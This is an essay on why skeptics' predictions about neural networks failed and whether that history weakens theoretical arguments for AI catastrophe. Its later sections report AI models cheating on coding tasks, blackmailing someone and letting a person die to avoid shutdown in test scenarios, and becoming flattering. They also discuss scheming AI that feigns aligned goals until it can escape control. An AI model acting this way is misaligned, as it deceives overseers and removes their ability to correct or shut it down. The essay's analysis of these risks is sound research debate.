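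Forecasts of a plateau often treat a current failure as permanent, but a flat stretch in a curve looks the same whether a method is exhausted or researchers are about to improve it. *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) described progress towards human-level AI as starting to resemble a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, although OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 earlier that year. In January 2024 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that another AI winter, a period when money and interest dry up, might be "just around the corner", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Brooks only said that it might happen, but nearly three years later it hasn't.

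People easily apply a limit on a bare model to a whole system. In a comment on Aaronson's 2023 post about being wrong about AI, Mark Srednicki wrote that he had seen nothing to suggest that even human-level AI was close, and noted that ChatGPT "hasn't even learned how to multiply yet". Transformers do have trouble learning to multiply long numbers in one go. But a chatbot can write out the steps or use a calculator, and when it does, this weakness hardly matters to someone who wants the answer.

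Srednicki also proposed a harder test, in which an AI would have to find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are, starting only from elementary facts. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a much deeper statement about primes, does not strictly pass this test, because Claude and Alpöge could draw on a huge library of existing mathematics. But it does show that trouble with multiplication was a poor guide to the mathematics AI would later do.

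### Does the diagnosis fit Dreyfus?

Dreyfus also took the steps that may explain why the other arguments failed. In 1965 he named three ways of handling information that he considered uniquely human: fringe consciousness (the vague awareness that draws a chess player's attention to a promising part of the board), telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He argued that digital computers lacked all three and so would make little progress on tasks where people rely on them. This assumes that the human way of doing those tasks is the only way. He also took the failures of particular programs as a sign that the limit was near, and Papert complained that most of these programs came from anthologies of early work.

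His claim about a particular method, that nobody would manage to write common sense down as rules, has held up, while his broader claim about digital computers in general has failed. This comparison is better evidence for the diagnosis than most of the cases in the table, because he made both claims at the same time and from the same evidence.

Stagnation alone was a poor guide, because Dreyfus had evidence of it for both common sense and chess, and chess programs later recovered. He had written that in nine years the only improvement in chess seemed to be that machines now played poorly on a full board instead of a six-by-six one. For common sense, unlike chess, he also had a regress argument about rules.

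Luck probably played some part. Armstrong and colleagues think Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons, but that readers in 1965 had good grounds to doubt him because he was an outsider contradicting the experts. They compare his report with the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Its four organisers included Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The organisers expected ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Armstrong and colleagues judge that the proposal should, by any reasonable standard, have been the more reliable forecast, but it was badly wrong.

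Dreyfus's mistakes about chess and digital computers also suggest that he had no special gift for prediction.

### Could anyone have known?

A kinder explanation of the failed arguments is that nobody could have foreseen what networks would do. Aaronson says in his own defence that, even with hindsight, he knows of no principle from which he should have predicted it, and Belkin remembers the learning theorists being in a similar position. A few people did expect something like it, notably the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but Kurzweil gave such precise dates that Aaronson could not believe his method was sound. The computer scientist Peter Norvig replied that he had the same doubts, but that Kurzweil's record was better than his own.

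In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues distinguished goals that people can reach by hard work with known methods from goals that need a new idea, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis. This helps explain why the timing was so hard to predict. Managers can often estimate how long the first kind will take, but nobody knows when a new idea will arrive, and Armstrong and colleagues noted that experts disagreed about which kind of goal AI was. Much of the progress since then has come from making networks larger, which is closer to the first kind than most experts expected.

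All this excuses people for failing to predict the outcome, but not for claiming that a theorem had settled the question. Anyone who read *Perceptrons* carefully in 1969 could see that its proofs covered only one trainable layer. According to *Investigating AI's Challenges in Reasoning and Explanation from a Historical Perspective* (2023), supporters of neural networks readily admitted that single-layer networks were severely limited, and called them a first stage. A reader could have correctly concluded, without hindsight, that the question was still open.

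Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar think that the AI winters had a mathematical side. They consider a field fragile when at least two of three problems occur together: its systems cannot represent what they need to, finding a solution takes too much computation, or the available data guarantee too little. They say the theorems did not cause the winters by themselves. Some of these theorems also cannot explain much about the timing. Blum and Rivest's result is as true now as it was in 1988, but the methods, data and computers have changed, and companies now train enormous networks routinely.

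Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that in the 1960s a perceptron needed an immense amount of calculation just to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones, while symbolic programs proved theorems in logic with little effort. It was therefore reasonable for a funder with a limited budget to spend less on neural networks. Declaring them dead requires much better evidence, and the brothers thought it was too early to do so for either approach.

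### The burden of proof

Aaronson made an error of his own that did not involve a theorem. In a 2009 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he said he knew of nothing that ruled out superhuman AI, but that it might take thousands of years. He thought this was a modest position, and described his uncertainty as being "in the exponent", meaning that he didn't know even roughly how many zeros the number of years would have.

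Taken literally, Aaronson's ignorance of the timing should have worried him more. Someone who considers 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years equally likely should give ten years a one-in-four chance, which is a good reason to start preparing. Instead, Aaronson treated his ignorance as a reason to expect that things would stay much the same. He later wrote that he had "placed the burden of proof only on those saying a dramatic change would happen", and he compared this to the world's slow reaction to COVID in early 2020.

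He also recalls thinking in 2014 that someone could build a much better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't already trying this, and assumed they had a good reason he didn't know about.

The lesson applies to optimists as well. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of an influential collection of AI papers, asked whether there was any reason to think that machines would never reach human intelligence. They answered "None whatever", since nobody had proved that any obstacle was insurmountable. Dreyfus replied with a parody in which an alchemist uses the same words about the philosopher's stone. Feigenbaum and Feldman put the whole burden of proof on the doubters, but the programs of 1963 could be on the wrong track even if nobody had proved human-level AI impossible. Aaronson later put the whole burden on those who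 expected change, although not knowing a route to human-level AI in 2009 was no proof that it was centuries away.

### Do we remember only the failures?

The cases in the table are famous, so they cannot show how often skeptics are right. Suppose critics make 100 claims that networks cannot do something, and 90 are right. Engineers give up on most of those 90 tasks, while the ten mistakes become famous. Anyone who studies only the famous cases will conclude that the critics are always wrong. The cases in the table also aren't independent, since Marcus repeated several of the older arguments. They do show that each of the five steps can lead intelligent people to a false conclusion, which is a reason to check any new argument for those steps.

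A fairer sample would be forecasts that someone wrote down in advance and scored regardless of the outcome. Brooks published such a list on 1 January 2018, with dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review it every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) finds that his predictions have held up pretty well and that, if anything, he was a little too optimistic about progress. He counts language models as the "next big thing" he had expected between 2023 and 2027, though he admits he had no idea what it would be.

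Brooks's list of predictions is valuable, but he scores it generously. He counted language models as the next big thing "beyond deep learning" that he had predicted, though a language model is a deep network. Many of his predictions are only that something will not happen before a certain year, so slow progress cannot refute them.

Brooks also changes his definitions. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 update, he agreed to count taxis as driverless even if remote staff can intervene, while confirming that 50 large US cities would not have such services before 2028. He had also predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Under the looser definition, Waymo's service seems to have refuted that prediction already, but he lists it as still open.

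Optimists have the same problem when they grade their own predictions. By one of the counts he commissioned, Kurzweil got 102 of 108 predictions for 2009 right. When Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers assess his predictions, 42% of the verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", and 46% were "false" or "weakly false".

Optimists made mistakes too, and a history of the skeptics' mistakes alone would make the optimists look much better than they were. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) says overconfident predictions are as old as the field and cites the 1958 newspaper coverage of the perceptron as an early example. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the forecast, and experts' dates were spread about as widely as non-experts'.

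### The danger of always beating the skeptics

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor worry that this history has made deep learning researchers too quick to dismiss critics. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, they write that researchers have often heard that networks can't do something, and have often proved the critics wrong. So when someone says it is impossible to predict who will commit a crime or do well in a job, researchers tend to assume that the critic is another uninformed outsider who will soon have to apologise.

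Narayanan and Kapoor think that predicting people's lives differs from recognising a face, because the answer isn't in the data. Suppose a court has identical records for 100 people, 30 of whom will be arrested again within two years. The best any program can do with those records is to predict that none of them will be arrested, which is right for 70. A larger network can't improve on this, and neither could a superhuman intelligence with only those records.

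More detailed records might raise the ceiling by dividing the 100 into groups with different risks. But some of what decides the outcome, such as losing a job next spring, hasn't happened yet when the court makes its prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to research in which complex methods hardly beat simple formulas at such tasks. On its own, that research shows only that current methods fail, and this failure could prove as temporary as the others. It is more convincing evidence of a lasting limit when combined with an explanation of which information is missing and why nobody can collect it.

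A later correction clarified that the claim was not that deep learning researchers believe they can predict the future accurately. The researchers were surprised to learn how low the accuracy was. Their surprise is understandable after so many successes, but those successes were on a different kind of problem. Networks learned grammar from training text that was full of it. A network predicting what a defendant will do next year has to work from a file that doesn't contain next year's events.

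## Who made the failed predictions, and do they count against theoretical arguments for AI risk?

Most of the people in this history who made failed predictions were capability skeptics, who doubted that neural networks would become powerful. AI risk pessimists expect powerful AI and fear it, so one can argue that the skeptics' record is no reason to dismiss the pessimists' warnings of catastrophe, even though those warnings also rest largely on theory. However, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, also underestimated neural networks.

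### What the forecasters thought about risk

| Person | Doubt or forecast about AI | View of AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin Minsky | Networks with many layers were probably a dead end | Described how a machine with a harmless goal might take over the Earth's resources |
| Noam Chomsky | A statistical model could not tell grammatical nonsense from the same words reversed | Feared in 2023 that machine learning would degrade science and ethics |
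| Gary Marcus | Common-sense questions need other tools besides deep learning | Worries about misuse and unreliable systems, but thinks extinction unlikely |
| Emily Bender | A system trained only on text will fail a sensitive test of understanding | Regards talk of extinction as hype |
| Yann LeCun | No model trained on text will learn that objects move with a table | Dismisses the danger |
| Steven Pinker | Larger models will probably keep making silly blunders | Dismisses the danger |
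| Scott Aaronson | Superhuman AI might take thousands of years | Gave extinction from the AI race about 2% in 2023 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years | Puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 50% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Adding transformer layers would not get as far as GPT-4 | Expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone |

Not all of these are skeptics' failures. Pinker's forecast still held in February 2026, and Hinton's failed because it was too optimistic about networks.

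Minsky still doubted neural networks after the invention of backpropagation. In *Logical vs. Analogical*, an essay from about 1990, he called purely numerical networks "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well", though he had a similar complaint about purely symbolic systems. Yet Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook also credits him with an early story about AI catastrophe, in which a machine sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis and takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers for the job.

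LeCun and Pinker doubt both AI's capability and its danger, and Pinker's two doubts are connected. He told Aaronson that progress only brings better gadgets, which would leave no general intelligence to fear. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he compared fear of an AI takeover to worrying that jet planes, which already fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. Someone who reasons this way has less reason to be calm each time a predicted limit on AI's capability turns out to be wrong.

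People who were right about neural networks also disagree about risk. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for the research behind deep learning are split. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence, while LeCun is dismissive. Yudkowsky and Soares take the split as a sign of an immature field, and add that a similar split among physicists would not be reassuring if engineers were already growing ever larger bombs that they did not understand.

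In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson agrees that the skeptics were wrong, but he is not a pessimist. He mocks colleagues who insisted that AI would first need a breakthrough in "semantics" or "compositionality". He puts the chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction at only about 2%, and thinks it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He accepts that a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips, but he rejects the pessimists' premise that a very intelligent system could easily have almost any goal, because he thinks education has tended to improve people's goals as well as their abilities. Nobody knows whether the same is true of machines.

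The table makes the two groups look more separate than they were. Jerry Fodor, Avrim Blum and Stuart Geman published their arguments when few researchers discussed AI catastrophe, so their silence about it does not make them optimists. Some separation is also to be expected, because a person who fears powerful machines has little reason to publish a proof that machines will stay weak. Even if no pessimist had made a failed prediction about networks, the pessimists' reasoning could still have the same faults as the skeptics'.

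### Yudkowsky on neural networks

Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, gave his view of neural networks in a blog post on 17 November 2008. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, summarises the post as a complaint that people treated logical AI and neural networks as two sides of a grand conflict, when they are just two designs among many.

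Yudkowsky was attacking a common sales pitch, which held that neural networks must be the answer because logical AI had failed for decades. He replied that the failure of one method does not show which other method will work. A computer stops if someone removes its power cord, but that doesn't mean an optimal computer would have a different processor. He added that neural networks had also failed to produce real AI for 30 years, though he thought this alone supported no conclusion. In a comment below the post he wrote, "I'm no fan of neurons".

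His defenders say that he was criticising a bad argument, not claiming that networks could not work, and that his main objection to networks was about safety. A paper he published the same year supports the second point well. In it, he complained that neural networks are opaque, so a user has no idea how one reaches its decisions. His nightmare was that researchers would end up with a catalogue of powerful, mature methods that could produce a dangerous AI but not a safe one. Many pessimists now think that this is roughly what has happened.

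His critics answer that someone who expected networks to succeed would not have written about them in this tone. In another post he made fun of people who still saw neural networks as a revolutionary idea by comparing them to "aging hippies". The critics also think the safety defence concedes too much, because if networks were the only approach that was going to work, anyone who hoped for a safer alternative had misjudged what each approach could do.

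In 2023, Yudkowsky said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had not expected stacking more transformer layers to lead all the way to artificial general intelligence, and that GPT-4 was "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, Yudkowsky said yes. In a talk that year, he guessed that building something smarter than humanity would take between zero and two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer.

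Some critics go further and say that until about 2016 Yudkowsky expected symbolic AI to win. The evidence for this is poor. It includes one person's memory of an online discussion, but in January 2026 that person looked up the old comments and called the memory unreliable. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that traditional symbolic AI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon.

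A leading pessimist made the same kind of mistake as the capability skeptics, though his was milder than most because he expected little of neural networks but did not claim that a principle ruled them out. His complaint that networks are opaque has held up much better, since researchers still cannot fully explain how a large network reaches its answers.

Yudkowsky has made other doubtful forecasts. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reviews the negative side of his record, and its author had the impression that a dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores a debate he began in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected that an AI would eventually improve itself so fast that it became far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours. He also thought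 a small group was more likely than a large industry to build real AI.

AI has improved over years, at some of the largest companies in the world. This counts against Yudkowsky's prediction that a small group would build it, but not against his prediction of a sudden jump, which he gave no date for. Hanson, who doubted the jump, also made a questionable judgement when he spoke favourably of Cyc, the project to write common sense down by hand.

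### Did the pessimists expect AI to misunderstand people?

In a 2007 parable, Yudkowsky imagined a genie that grants wishes too literally. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you wish for her to be far from its centre. The genie flings her out of the building. Your wish didn't say that you wanted her alive and unhurt, and Yudkowsky's point was that a complete wish would have to include a great deal. GPT-4 does not behave like this genie, so in 2023 some people said the pessimists had been wrong about how hard it is to teach a machine what people want. The pessimists answered that they had always expected a very intelligent AI to understand what people want, and that the difficulty was in making it care about that.

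Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought that this exchange ran together three different achievements:

1. The AI understands what people value.
2. People can get an open and usable judgement from it about how good an outcome is.
3. The AI acts on that judgement because it cares about it.

Matthew Barnett agreed that the pessimists had never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about them. But he argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had also expected it to be hard to get a usable judgement about those values from an AI. Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants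 a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room as a fairly realistic picture of AI. He said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about.

Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 usually does what people mean and can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. He concluded that the pessimists should see the whole problem as somewhat easier than they had thought.

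Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread him. In his view, putting human values into an AI's preferences is much harder than putting them into its predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine, which might need good bearings but is impossible for other reasons. He also said that nobody had foreseen GPT-4, so he had not worded his old essays to prevent this misunderstanding.

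Some of the disagreement is about what "values" means. GPT-4 can report human values quite well if they are what people say when asked, but neither it nor a random person can report what people would want after much longer and wiser reflection. However, Barnett quoted Yudkowsky's statement that he was not asking for perfect morality, only for an AI that would not kill everyone. By that standard, an ordinary person's judgement would already be very useful to a machine that acted on it.

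Barnett admitted a year later that he had phrased the essay carelessly, and he restated its main point. Around 2015, people who worried about AI commonly imagined a system that would pursue a slightly wrong goal to a disastrous extreme. Language models have general abilities, yet they rarely take instructions to such extremes.

Barnett is right that the pessimists' writings present the difficulty of specifying a goal as a serious part of the problem, and that this part turned out to be easier than they suggested. In one example that is hard to dismiss, he notes that Yudkowsky praised a 2010 remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Machines now understand English sentences very well, but they do not control the Earth's destiny. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, has acknowledged that neither of them expected machines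 to be this good at language so early.

Yudkowsky is also right that a model's answers to moral questions do not show what it would do if it had the power to ignore people, because it could give the right answers without being inclined to act on them. The pessimists therefore lost a supporting argument but not their main claim, which is about what an AI will end up wanting.

### From failed theories to AI risk

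The argument against the pessimists can be stated in four steps:

1. Theoretical arguments about what neural networks would do have often been wrong.
2. The arguments for AI catastrophe are also theoretical.
3. A kind of argument that has often been wrong deserves little weight until someone tests it.
4. Therefore the arguments for AI catastrophe deserve little weight.

AI Optimists' well-known February 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, comes close to this reasoning. It addresses the fear that a future AI will scheme, pretending to share its developers' goals until it can escape their control. One argument for this fear is that a schemer could have almost any goal, since it will behave well in training whatever it secretly wants, whereas an honest AI must have one of a few harmless goals. On this argument, training is likely to produce a schemer because there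 are more possible schemers than possible honest AIs.

The same reasoning would have wrongly predicted that large networks overfit, because far more settings of the weights fit the training data and fail on new cases than fit the data and generalise. The prediction fails because training does not choose among these settings at random. AI Optimists describe an experiment in which researchers looked for bad settings near the path that training took. The settings they found got nearly every training example right but fewer than 53% of new ones, when guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training ended at a setting that got 98.5% of new examples right.

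Joe Carlsmith, who had written a long report on scheming, replied that it was reasonable to fear overfitting before anyone knew the result, and that its absence does not show which goals training favours. Another reply was that researchers had worked hard to prevent overfitting, so their success is no guide to problems that remain unsolved. The history only partly supports this second reply. Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers generalised well without the usual precautions against overfitting, but the networks' carefully chosen design made a large difference.

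The comparison with overfitting is good evidence against the bare counting argument, but it does not show that training favours honest goals. A network can still learn a goal its designers did not intend, as an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues illustrates. They trained a network to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and going right had both earned full reward in training, and the network had learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer, which is encouraging if developers know what to vary.

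In *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, attack the pessimists without mentioning the skeptics' failures. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares have no theory that makes testable predictions about current AI systems. They argue that if a theory of training only makes predictions about future superintelligences, no observation can count against it until it is too late to matter. They are not asking for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists, which would be unreasonable. They compare the theory to a suspicion that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Everything the colleague has done is consistent with such a plan, but the suspicion is unreasonable without specific evidence.

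Barnett and his co-authors would be justified in demanding predictions even if every skeptic in this history had been right, but they rely on theory too. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for having children and produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. Barnett and his co-authors answer that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every weight in a network. They think training is more like bringing up a child, and a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will usually condemn it too. Both arguments are plausible, but both concern mechanisms that nobody has observed in a superintelligence.

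### "Cannot" and "might"

Pessimists could reply that the skeptics claimed networks cannot do certain things, while arguments about risk are about what a capable system might do. A single working network refutes a claim that networks cannot do something. The claim that something might go wrong is much weaker and needs much less support, just as asking for a new bridge to be inspected doesn't require proof that it will fall down.

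This reply works for moderate warnings, but Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim. They write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". This is close to saying that training cannot find weights that give a network good goals, which makes it a claim about learnability, like several that failed. Critics can fairly ask why it should fare better. But it is harder to test than the earlier claims, which a successful training run would have refuted at once. It is much harder to tell whether a network's goals are good than whether it answers questions correctly.

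Another reply is that the skeptics' mistakes make the danger more urgent, since powerful AI arrives sooner than they expected. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI will far surpass people by 2040, and a 10% chance that such an AI would cause a catastrophe. The chance of both is 2%. If this person raises the first figure to 80% because of the skeptics' failures, the total rises to 8%. The same history might also make them trust the theory of catastrophe less, but that would not necessarily bring the total below 2%. If they also halved the second figure to 5%, the total would be 4%.

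In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares argues that theory's poor record is itself a reason for worry. Engineers can test an AI in the laboratory, but at some point it will have a real opportunity to take power, which a test cannot fully reproduce. He compares this to making Bob the mock dictator of a town to test whether he would be a good dictator of the country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour shows little about what he would do with an army. Developers will need a theory to predict the real case from the test, and theories often fail when first applied to new conditions. Newton's mechanics, for example, was extremely successful but would still misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light.

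Barnett and his co-authors deny that there will be one sharp moment of this kind. They expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages in which, like Microsoft, it is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. This would give developers time to find and correct problems. Soares's argument is stronger the more sudden the change is, and how sudden it will be is another question on which everyone has had to rely on theory.

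The critics' best reply is that skeptics and pessimists both extrapolate from mechanisms they have not observed. Minsky and Papert guessed what training would fail to find in networks with many layers, and Yudkowsky and Soares guess what goals it will find in networks far more capable than today's. Both pairs may have made one of the mistakes that misled the skeptics, such as applying a result about one kind of system to all of them. The evolution argument, for example, is based on a different kind of optimiser. But anyone who gives an assurance that training will keep producing friendly systems makes a similar mistake if they treat the present as permanent.

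The history therefore supports giving less weight to any confident theory about networks, including theories that predict everything will turn out well. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* describes roughly this view. Garfinkel thought that working on AI was among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that the classic arguments for catastrophe had received too little scrutiny given the millions of dollars and many careers that depended on them.

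### What misbehaviour can test

AI systems now misbehave often enough to provide some evidence about the arguments for AI risk. In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list examples that they think their theory predicts. Claude models blackmailed someone in a test scenario and regularly cheated on coding tasks. In a fictional scenario that testers wrote, several companies' models chose to let a person die to avoid being shut down. The chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update. Models were still cheating on some tasks in 2026.

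| Observation | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Models cheat on coding tasks | Whether rewarding a score reliably produces what developers wanted. It does not | Whether a model has lasting goals of its own |
| Models blackmail or kill in invented scenarios | Whether a model can choose harm when the situation pushes it that way. It can | How often it would do so in real use, and whether it took the scenario seriously |
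| A chatbot becomes hateful or flattering | Whether developers can foresee the effects of their changes. They sometimes cannot | Whether the behaviour would survive the next correction |
| Models usually help people as intended | Whether capable AI follows instructions with disastrous literalness. It rarely does | What a model would do if people could no longer stop it |

Barnett and his co-authors read the same list as evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect AI to have alien goals. Blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are all human behaviours, and a model could have learned them from the human writing it was trained on. They are right that the list does not show alien goals. But a commenter on their essay noted that an AI could be dangerous without alien goals, just as a selfish human with superhuman intelligence would be. Barnett and his co-authors answer that such behaviour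 is rare in chatbots, as it is in people. That is reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about a system that could do great harm by misbehaving once.

Good behaviour is also weak evidence on the main question, because both sides expect it at this stage. Suppose someone thinks two theories are equally likely. Under the first, training makes AI reliably friendly, and there is a 99% chance that today's chatbots would behave as well as they do. Under the second, AI will turn on people once it is strong enough, but a weak AI is likely to behave well, so the chance is 90%. After seeing the chatbots behave well, this person should assign the friendly theory a probability of 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%. If the chance under the pessimistic theory were only 50%, the result would be about 66%.

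The calculation depends on a figure the pessimists would have given in advance, and they published none. Barnett and his co-authors suspect that the pessimists would have called almost any behaviour consistent with their theory. A commenter on the essay replied that some dangers may not appear until models are very capable, so people have to reason about them before there is anything to observe. That is a legitimate reason to take the argument seriously without evidence, but it doesn't justify counting each new case of cheating as confirmation while dismissing good behaviour as uninformative.

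Experiments like the one with the coin offer a fairer test. Researchers can train a network on a task that fits several goals, ask both sides to predict in writing which goal it will learn, and then change the situation to see who was right. Repeating this with larger networks would show whether unintended goals become more or less common. The results would show whose theory of training makes better predictions, though not what an AI would do if it had the power to resist its developers.
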